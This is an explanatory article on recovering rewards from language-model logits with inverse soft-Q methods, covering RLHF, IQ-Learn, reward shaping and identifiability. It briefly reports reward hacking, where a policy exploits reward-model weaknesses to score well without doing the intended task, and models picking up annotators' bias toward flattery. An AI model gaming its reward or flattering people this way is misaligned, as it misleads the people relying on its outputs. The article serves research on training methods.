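# Recovering Rewards from Language Models Without Preference Data: Inverse Soft-Q Methods and RLHF

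## What does learning from preference data involve, and what could replace it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses labelled to show which one people judged better. Developers first use this data to fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022, and it has been a standard part of building AI assistants since. Preference data is slow and expensive to gather.

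Inverse soft-Q methods aim to obtain a reward without preference data. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These methods treat the logits as estimates of long-run value and work backwards to a reward under which the behaviour of the model, or of the people it learned from, would be the best available.

### Text generation as a series of choices

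In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions that move it from state to state and collects rewards along the way. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation in these terms with an example. The first state is the prompt "The color of the sky". The model picks the token "is", so the next state is "The color of the sky is". It then picks "blue". Generation ends when the model picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

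Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the response. The state at step $t$ is everything so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, the action is the next token, $a_t = y_t$, and the next state is the two joined together. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each next token in each context. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response:

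$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This token-level decision process is in one way easier than most reinforcement learning problems, because the effect of each action is known. Adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, whereas a robot has to learn what happens when it pushes a cup. The reward is the difficult part. The process has no built-in reward, such as winning a game, so the reward has to come from data, as Sun and van der Schaar stress.

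Another common description is coarser. It treats the prompt as the state and the entire response as one action, as in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Both descriptions fit the same model, and the coarser one is enough for much of RLHF. Inverse soft-Q methods need the token-level description because they assign a reward to each token.

### The three stages of RLHF

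A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and often does not answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this with demonstrations: prompts paired with responses that the model should imitate. Training maximises the log-probability of the demonstrated tokens,

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Up to a correction for length, every token counts equally, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out, whether it carries the answer or is a comma. InstructGPT's developers used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, by Lambert's account.

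The second stage produces the reward model. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

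To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of a response, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance of either choice. A gap of one point means that annotators pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of two points about 88%. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices:

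$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss on a pair is about 0.31 when the response the annotators preferred scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so training changes the scores most where they conflict with the annotators' choices.

The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so preference data cannot determine the scores themselves. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt does not change any predicted choice. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

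In the third stage the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically one called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

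Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference model. Liu and colleagues warn that without this penalty, the policy may move far from the SFT model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

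The InstructGPT project ran these stages on a modest scale, with 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers who use RLHF in production keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

### The policy that RLHF aims at

The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution, and most of the theory behind inverse methods grows out of it. The derivation, which Lambert sets out in full, takes a few lines. Fix a prompt $x$ and write the objective as a single average over responses:

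$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big].$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model, with a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one:

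$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

After this substitution, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$. It is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

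The optimal policy is thus the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and one scores a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy chooses the better response 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it chooses that response about 99.995% of the time, so when $\beta$ is small, even small differences in score have a large effect on the policy.

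Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, since the sum runs over every possible response, and developers therefore approach the optimum step by step with algorithms such as PPO. But the formula can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The optimal policy and the reference model together determine the reward of each response, up to a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this identity to train a policy on comparisons without first building a reward model. Inverse soft-Q methods recover rewards from a policy in a similar way, but one token at a time. They rely on the strong assumption that the policy is optimal, or nearly optimal, for some useful reward.

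### One score for many tokens

Annotators compare complete responses, so the reward model learns to score complete responses. In the token-level process this means that the reward is zero at every step except the last:

$$r(s_t, a_t) = 0 \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad r(s_T, a_T) = r(x, y).$$

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, trace the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which actions earned the reward, to this sparsity. Suppose the model completes "The color of the sky" with "is green" and gets a low score. Only "green" is wrong, but a basic learning rule lowers the probability of both tokens because it multiplies the gradient for the whole response by one number. The error tends to average out over many samples, since "is" also appears in responses that score well, but more samples are needed when responses run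 to thousands of tokens. PPO reduces the number needed by using a value model, another network that predicts the final score from a partial response.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a KL penalty applies at every token and the reward model's score is added at the end-of-sequence token. But the penalty measures only how far the policy departs from the reference model, not whether the departure is good or bad.

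Developers can instead label each step of a piece of reasoning and train a process reward model on those labels, but this requires much more annotation. Inverse soft-Q methods aim to provide a reward for each token without extra labelling. If the token rewards in each response add up to the reward the whole response would otherwise receive, the best policy stays the same and learning becomes faster and more stable. Otherwise, training has a different goal, which needs to be justified.

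### What preference data costs

Preference data is expensive to collect. According to the chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a smaller contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000, and delivery typically takes six weeks. The responses being compared should also come from the model in training or a closely related one, so the comparisons become less useful as the model changes. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

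The labels are noisy as well. Annotators want different things, which Liu and colleagues treat as a basic statistical difficulty of RLHF because the standard method fits one reward function to everyone. Some errors are systematic. Lambert lists biases toward long answers, flattery, and responses that merely begin well, and a model trained on such labels can pick up the same biases.

Wang and colleagues note that RLHF with PPO also requires keeping four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

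The most basic problem is that the reward model only approximates what people want, while training optimizes the policy to score well on it. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so as the policy changes, it produces text further from anything the annotators saw. The reward model then has to extrapolate rather than interpolate, as Pan and colleagues put it. This can lead to reward hacking, where the policy scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A reward recovered without annotators is not necessarily any safer.

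### Automatic checkers, and where they stop

Some tasks don't require preference data. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code against tests, and assign a reward of one or zero. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works this way, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant paradigm for post-training large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

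Preference-based training is still in use. Lambert describes current practice as a combination of SFT, preference training and verifiable rewards, and says reasoning models still go through a good deal of RLHF. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, an influential 2025 reasoning model, combined checkable problems with preference-based reward models. For open-ended tasks, where no program can verify the answer, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer option in which a language model grades each response against a written list of criteria. The reward then depends heavily on the quality of the grader.

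Checkers also don't solve the credit assignment problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the usual verifiable reward is a single number given at the end of an attempt, so it doesn't identify where a failed attempt went wrong. The case for inverse methods in 2026 is therefore strongest for open-ended writing and conversation, though they may also help by supplying token-level detail on problems that a program can already check.

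### Learning from demonstrations

The SFT stage already relies on a different kind of human data, called demonstrations. A demonstration is a prompt with a response that someone regards as expert behaviour, and no second response to compare it with. Imitation learning copies the behaviour directly, and SFT is its simplest form. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the expert's goal. It looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so, then trains a policy on that reward.

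Learning a reward first, rather than imitating demonstrations directly, can help when the model's text stops resembling the demonstrations. This can happen to an imitator after a single mistake, and further mistakes then become more likely. Sun and van der Schaar cite a theoretical bound from 2011 under which the expected number of errors can grow with the square of the text's length. If the learner practises on its own attempts and an expert supplies the right choice at each point, the bound grows only in proportion to length. A language model can produce as many attempts as its owner will pay for, but no expert is available to correct them all, so a recovered reward might take the expert's place.

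Learning a reward from demonstrations calls for caution because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the demonstrations alone do not determine a single reward. Demonstrations also take work to produce. Lambert observes, as do Sun and van der Schaar, that people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one, which is much of why researchers adopted comparisons for RLHF. Replacing comparisons with demonstrations saves labour mainly where the demonstrations already exist, as they do in any project that has been through SFT.

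### Three senses of "without preference data"

"Without preference data" can mean that training uses no human comparisons. Much ordinary preference training now fits this definition, because a strong language model often does the comparing. Lambert reports that most popular datasets for DPO-style training are made this way. This training still uses preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss, and the trained model may inherit the judge model's biases.

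It can also mean that there is no separate reward model. DPO meets this condition while using exactly the same human comparisons as RLHF.

The strictest reading of "without preference data" is that training uses no human information at all. No ordinary language model could meet that standard, because people wrote most of the text it was pretrained on. A more practical reading allows the human information already in the starting model but no further human input.

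Inverse soft-Q methods and related methods meet different conditions from this list. A method that learns from demonstrations needs no comparisons, but someone still has to write the demonstrations. If it computes the reward from the policy's logits, it needs no reward network either. Discriminator-based methods also avoid comparisons, but they need a separate network, a classifier trained to tell demonstrations from the model's responses. A method that takes its reward from the logits of an existing model can work without any new labels. Those logits still reflect all of the model's training, so if that training included RLHF, human comparisons have already shaped the reward.

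## How can a reward be recovered from a policy, and how much of it is determined?

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning provides the theory needed to recover a reward from a model's logits. Under this theory, a policy determines how good each complete response is relative to other responses to the same prompt, but not how the credit for a response is divided among its tokens.

### Soft values and the softmax policy

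In ordinary reinforcement learning, an optimal policy can always pick the highest-valued action and ignore the rest. Anyone watching such a policy learns which action is best in each state but not by how much. Language models spread probability over many tokens, and entropy-regularised reinforcement learning suits policies of this kind because it adds a bonus for randomness at every step:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \Big[ r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \Big], \qquad H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

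The entropy $H$ is zero when the policy always picks the same token and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The temperature $\alpha$ scales the entropy bonus.

The KL penalty in RLHF, with weight $\beta$, is the same as an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$ plus an extra reward of $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$ for each token. A reward recovered from an RLHF-trained model will therefore include this extra term, which favours tokens that are likely under the reference model.

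The soft Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ plus everything an optimal policy collects afterwards, entropy bonuses included. The soft value $V(s)$ is the same quantity measured before the choice of action. In text, the next state $s'$ is simply $s$ with the token $a$ appended, so

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'),$$

with $V = 0$ once the response has ended. In environments where an action can have several outcomes, $V(s')$ becomes an average over them, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 usually multiplies it. Work on text often sets $\gamma = 1$. Sun and van der Schaar point out what this implies: a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is then worth as much as a correct answer of 300.

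In each state, the policy has to balance high Q-values against randomness. It maximises $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)]$, which has the same form as the RLHF objective for complete responses and the same kind of solution:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)}, \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

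The temperature $\alpha$ appears twice in the formula for $V$. It scales the Q-values inside the exponential, and outside the logarithm it converts the result back into units of reward. Both factors are needed for $V(s)$ to approach the largest Q-value in the state, as it should, when $\alpha$ shrinks to zero.

Dividing one formula by the other gives an identity that the rest of the theory uses constantly:

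$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

These equations are normally used to compute a policy from a known reward. For text, one can solve them by starting at the end of each response and working backwards. Where there is no end, one can start from any guess and apply the equations repeatedly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that this repeated procedure converges to a unique soft Q-function for each reward when the discount factor is below 1.

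### Running the equations backwards

A language model also turns its logits into probabilities with a softmax. At $\alpha = 1$ its logits therefore have the same mathematical form as soft Q-values, and one can ask which reward would have produced them. Rearranging the equation for $Q$ answers this:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s').$$

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, named this formula the inverse soft Bellman operator and proved that, for a fixed policy, it pairs every Q-function with exactly one reward. Substituting the identity above gives a second version:

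$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s').$$

When these rewards are added up over a response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value at the prompt survives:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(s_1),$$

where $s_1$ is the prompt alone. A response's total recovered reward is its log-probability, in units of $\alpha$, plus a constant for the prompt.

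A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a language has two tokens, A and B, every response is two tokens long, and $\alpha = 1$. At the start, or root, the logits are 2 for A and 1 for B. After a first A they are 1 and 0, and after a first B they are 0 and 0. The soft values are

$$V(\text{root}) = \log(e^2 + e^1) = 2.313, \quad V(\text{A}) = \log(e^1 + e^0) = 1.313, \quad V(\text{B}) = \log 2 = 0.693.$$

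The first token's reward is its logit minus the value of the state it leads to, which is $2 - 1.313 = 0.687$ for A and $1 - 0.693 = 0.307$ for B. The second token ends the response, so its reward is just its logit.

| Response | First reward | Second reward | Total | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.687 | 1 | 1.687 | −0.627 | 53.4% |
| AB | 0.687 | 0 | 0.687 | −1.627 | 19.7% |
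| BA | 0.307 | 0 | 0.307 | −2.006 | 13.4% |
| BB | 0.307 | 0 | 0.307 | −2.006 | 13.4% |

Each total is the log-probability plus 2.313, the value at the root. This constant serves as $\log Z(x)$ in the RLHF formula, and computing it here takes only one log-sum-exp over the first token's logits. This saves a lot of computation, but it requires the logits to be the correct Q-values, which we cannot confirm from the policy alone.

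### The same policy with different token rewards

Adding 3 to both logits after A makes them 4 and 3 but leaves every probability the same, because a softmax depends only on differences between logits. The value after A rises from 1.313 to 4.313. The reward for the first A becomes $2 - 4.313 = -2.313$, and the reward for the second becomes 4. The total for AA is still 1.687.

In the first set of token rewards, A is a better opening than B. In the second, A looks like a serious mistake because its reward is 2.6 points lower than B's, although the next token's reward more than makes up the difference. A training method that used only immediate rewards would learn to open with A from the first set and with B from the second. A method that also adds up all later rewards would learn the same policy from both.

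The change is an instance of potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, with zero at the end of a response, and replace the reward by

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the example, $\Phi$ is $-3$ after a first A and zero elsewhere, so the reward for the first A falls by 3 and the reward for whichever token follows it rises by 3. $\Phi(s)$ can be thought of as a reward added on arriving in a state and subtracted on leaving it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form never changes which policies are optimal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains this by the same cancellation as before, in which the added terms sum to a constant that depends on the starting state but not on the policy.

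The result also holds for entropy-regularised policies, because shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, which does not change the softmax.

The theorem also has a converse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant, potential-based shaping is the only change guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions about the environment or the original reward. In a particular environment, other changes may also be harmless.

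In a special case common in work on language models, $\Phi$ equals the soft value $V$ and the shaped reward is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Both tokens of AA then earn −0.313. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that the log-probability is always a valid solution to the inverse problem, with a soft value of zero in every state. Because every state is worth the same, an agent with this reward considers only the current step.

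A model's log-probabilities are therefore a valid reward, and so are the rewards computed from its raw logits. The two differ only in $V$, which depends on a constant that can be added to all of a state's logits without changing the model's output. Standard training doesn't directly constrain this constant, because the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to a state's logits sums to zero. The constant may still drift as a side effect of other changes to the network.

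Logits of 1 and 0 produce the same softmax probabilities as logits of 4 and 3, yet they yield different rewards. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues, contrary to this example, that the softmax does determine the reward, because the model must normalise over its vocabulary at every step and this anchors the potential function. The paper describes its reward as the one with the smallest norm. A smallest-norm rule can select a single reward, but the rule is an extra choice by the researcher, and nothing in the data implies that the selected reward is the true one.

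### Inverse reinforcement learning as a game

The worked example took the logits as given. Starting from demonstrations instead, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning sets up a game between a reward and a policy. With $\alpha = 1$,

$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - H(\pi) - \psi(r),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's total entropy over a response and $\psi$ is a penalty on the reward, called the regulariser. One player chooses a reward that scores the demonstrations above the policy's own responses. The other chooses a policy that closes the gap while staying as random as possible. At the solution, neither can improve by changing its choice alone.

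Solving the game directly takes a lot of computation, because each candidate reward requires a full round of reinforcement learning before we know how to adjust it. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced in 2016, instead alternates small updates to a policy and to a classifier that serves as the reward, but Garg and colleagues note that this kind of adversarial training is often unstable.

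IQ-Learn removes the second player. The argument has three steps. First, replace the unknown reward by $Q(s,a) - V(s')$, which loses nothing because rewards and Q-functions pair off one to one. Second, note that the best policy for that reward is already known: it is the softmax of $Q$. Third, the most that any policy can earn from that reward, entropy included, is the soft value at the prompt. The whole inner contest therefore shrinks to a single term. In the undiscounted form that suits text, what remains is

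$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\sum_t \varphi\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[V(s_1)\big], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

The function $\varphi$ determines the regulariser, and $\varphi(r) = r$ means that there is none. Garg and colleagues prove that their objective is concave in $Q$, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. This result applies when $Q$ is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. When $Q$ is a neural network, the objective may not be concave in the network's parameters, so training can still fail, but it avoids the instability of training two networks against each other.

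Without a regulariser, the values cancel along each demonstration, and the objective becomes the log-likelihood that SFT maximises. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence in *Beyond Imitation* and build on it.

### What the regulariser does

In the game, the penalty $\psi$ determines how the method measures the gap between policy and demonstrations. With no penalty, the reward player can gain without limit wherever the policy takes some action less often than the demonstrators do, so the game ends only when the two match exactly. Garg and colleagues work out three milder versions. If rewards must stay within a fixed range, the policy minimises the total variation distance to the demonstrators' behaviour. If rewards must vary smoothly, it minimises the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If large rewards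 incur a squared penalty, it minimises a chi-squared divergence.

The squared penalty corresponds to $\varphi(r) = r - c\,r^2$, where $c$ sets its strength. This function rises until $r = 1/(2c)$ and then falls. With $c = 1/4$, for example, there is nothing to gain from giving a demonstrated token a reward above 2. Putting this $\varphi$ into the objective and cancelling the values as before gives

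$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}} \sum_t \Big[ \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - c\,\big(\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big)^2 \Big].$$

In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) derive an objective of this form for language models, with a discount factor on the later value. They describe it as SFT plus a temporal-difference penalty, which penalizes mismatches between values at successive steps. Setting $c$ to zero gives plain SFT.

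The regulariser also selects one reward from the many that shaping allows. The first term in the brackets depends only on the policy, so shaping doesn't change it, but shaping does change the squared term. In the worked example, the squared rewards of AA add up to about 1.5 with the original logits and 21.4 after the shift by 3, so the penalty is smaller for the original.

The penalty would be even smaller for another version. Suppose AA is the only demonstration. Subtracting 1 from both logits after A and 1.687 from both logits at the root leaves the policy unchanged, but both tokens of AA now earn exactly zero, so the penalty vanishes, and the other three responses have negative totals. If a method could set the logits in every context separately, then with a single demonstration per prompt the squared penalty would move the rewards of demonstrated tokens to zero without affecting the policy.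 The penalty does influence the policy when a network shares parameters across contexts, because it cannot then adjust each value freely, or when a prompt has several different demonstrated responses, because they can all earn zero only if the policy makes them equally likely. Whether or not the penalty affects the policy, the size of an individual token's reward depends a good deal on which penalty is chosen.

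Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on simulated robots and video games. With a single demonstration, it scored 5,227 on a humanoid walking task, against 5,313 for the expert, 645 for the next best method in that comparison and 233 for GAIL. On the Atari games they tried, with 20 demonstrations, it scored three to seven times as high as earlier imitation methods on a normalised scale. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the correlation between recovered and true rewards was 0.99.

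These are strong results for imitation, and the Hopper figure shows that a recovered reward can come very close to the one the designers wrote. But that comparison was possible only because the simulator has a known true reward, which text does not. The paper also lists as a limitation that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they do not transfer easily to an environment with different dynamics.

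### How much a policy determines

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the ambiguity exactly. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and choose any function $v$ of the state whatsoever. Then one and only one reward makes the policy optimal with $v$ as its soft value:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big].$$

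The policy supplies the first term and says nothing about the others.

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers and leaves $n$ undetermined. The worked example has three states where a token is still to be chosen, so there are six rewards and three undetermined numbers. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the policy leaves only one number in 100,000 undetermined, but that number determines how credit passes from one position to the next, which token-level rewards are supposed to show.

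In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked how much of the reward can be recovered from several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply. An entropy-regularised policy determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that keep its expected reward the same. Appending a token has only one possible outcome, so in text the policy determines the reward up to shaping alone.

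They also show that even noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, following a Bradley-Terry type of model, leave shaping undetermined. Preference data on complete responses therefore cannot determine token-level rewards either. Comparisons of fragments could determine them, including comparisons of a single step with no step at all, but annotators in RLHF do not normally make such comparisons. In the ideal case, demonstrations and ordinary preference data both reveal how much better each complete response to a prompt is than the others, but they require different assumptions about the people who supplied them.

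For many purposes the ambiguity does no harm. Skalse and colleagues identify which uses can tolerate the ambiguity left by each kind of data, and shaping makes no difference when the reward is used to train a policy in the same environment. The ambiguity matters when a method treats individual token rewards as meaningful, for example by clipping them, ranking tokens by them or cutting a response short before the later rewards arrive. Totals from different prompts are no more comparable than the scores of a reward model trained on preference data, since adding 3 to both logits at the root raises all four totals by 3 without changing the policy.

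### Would a second environment or temperature help?

Behaviour in a second setting can show that a guess about $v$ is wrong. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward but different discount factors, or face sufficiently different transition rules, their policies together can determine the reward up to a single constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that comparing two settings fails if shaping in one environment and a different shaping in the other can produce the same altered reward.

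In the worked example, observing a second agent with a different discount factor would reveal the added 3. To an agent that doesn't discount the future, a loss of 3 now and a gain of 3 on the next token cancel out. An agent that does discount values the later gain less, so it would choose A as its first token less often. Two constants would still be unknown, one for all first tokens and one for all second tokens, so even this small tree does not fully satisfy the theorem's condition.

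Such data seems hard to obtain for text. Nobody has two groups of writers who share a reward but have different, known discount factors. Different transition rules would require something like a keyboard that sometimes replaces the chosen token with another, and writers who know this and plan for it. Collecting more prompts does not provide a second environment, because a new prompt adds new states, each with its own unknown value, and leaves the rule for appending tokens unchanged.

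Observing the best policy at a second temperature reveals nothing more about the token rewards, because shaping shifts the value of a state by the same amount at every temperature. The result from Skalse and colleagues gives the same ambiguity at every temperature, and the tree example illustrates this. Under the first set of rewards, the best policy at $\alpha = 2$ opens with A 61.6% of the time, down from 73.1%. The second set, with −2.313 for the first A and 4 for the next, also gives 61.6%.

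Cao and colleagues consider two other ways to identify the reward, but the structure of text appears to rule out both. The first applies when tasks have a deadline and the reward for an action in a given state does not change over time. An agent close to the deadline has little future to consider, so comparing its behaviour there with its earlier behaviour can reveal the values. But this requires some time at which every state is reachable, and a 50-token text can occur only at step 50. The second restricts the reward to depend only on the current state. With deterministic transitions, this identifies the reward only if all states are linked through chains of shared predecessors. Two texts share a predecessor only when they differ only in their last token, so a token tree splits into small unconnected groups.

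### What it costs to assume good demonstrators

According to Pan and colleagues, the theory behind endogenous rewards, which apply the inverse operator to a language model's own logits, assumes that the training data consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. Cao and colleagues prove that every policy that gives each action some probability is exactly optimal for some reward. This includes the policy of a model that writes nonsense, so being optimal for some reward does not distinguish a good model from a bad one. The substantive part of the expert-data assumption is that the recovered reward matches what people want.

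The method treats demonstrators' errors as preferences. Suppose demonstrators answer an arithmetic question correctly 70% of the time and give the same wrong answer the other 30%. At $\alpha = 1$, the recovered reward is higher for the correct answer by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If a common misconception makes the wrong answer more frequent, the recovered reward is higher for the wrong answer, and more data of the same kind will not correct this. Preference data can also favour the wrong answer.

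Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how much error small departures from the assumed behaviour can cause in the recovered reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from zero to one, where zero means that both rank all policies in the same order. Their central theorem covers every model of behaviour in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including entropy-regularised policies. Under any such model, two rewards can be almost as far apart as the scale allows and still produce arbitrarily similar policies.

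Near-ties show how this can happen. If one token's logit is 0.02 above another's, a choice between the two splits 50.5% to 49.5%. If it is 0.02 below, the percentages swap, so a shift of one percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Rare tokens cause a related problem, because the reward depends on the logarithm of the probability. Estimating a token's probability at 0.01% when it is 0.1% hardly affects the model's output, but it changes the reward by 2.3 points. Reinforcement learning can then push the policy toward the kinds of text that the demonstrations covered least.

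The theorem describes the worst case over all possible rewards, so typical errors may be smaller. If demonstrators strongly and consistently favour one response, small errors in the estimated policy will not reverse the order. Skalse and Abate also note that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the negative results, provided the restricted set still contains the true reward.

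Assuming the wrong temperature for the demonstrators is harmless for ranking policies, but assuming the wrong discount factor can be serious even when the error is tiny. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved the temperature result earlier in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Halving the assumed temperature halves the recovered reward, which leaves the order of policies unchanged. The discount factor matters because shaping that is neutral for one discount factor is not neutral for another. In the worked tree, adding 10 instead of 3 to both logits after A gives rewards that still reproduce the original policy if training counts later rewards in full. If training discounts them by a factor of 0.9, the Q-value of opening with A falls to 0.869, below B's 0.931, and the policy opens with B slightly more often than with A. Anyone who trains on rewards recovered with $\gamma = 1$ should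 therefore keep $\gamma = 1$ in training, or first choose a version of the rewards in which the values stay small.

How much all this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate distinguish using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate from using it to find out what someone wants. For imitation, the recovered reward is good enough if the resulting policy behaves like the expert, as IQ-Learn's did. A reward model that will be used to judge new responses has to represent the preferences themselves correctly. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which shows that one cannot infer both what an agent wants and how well it pursues it from a single set of behaviour, even with a general preference for simple explanations, so some information about the demonstrators' competence has to come from elsewhere.

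## What do preference labels add when the model itself is treated as a Q-function?

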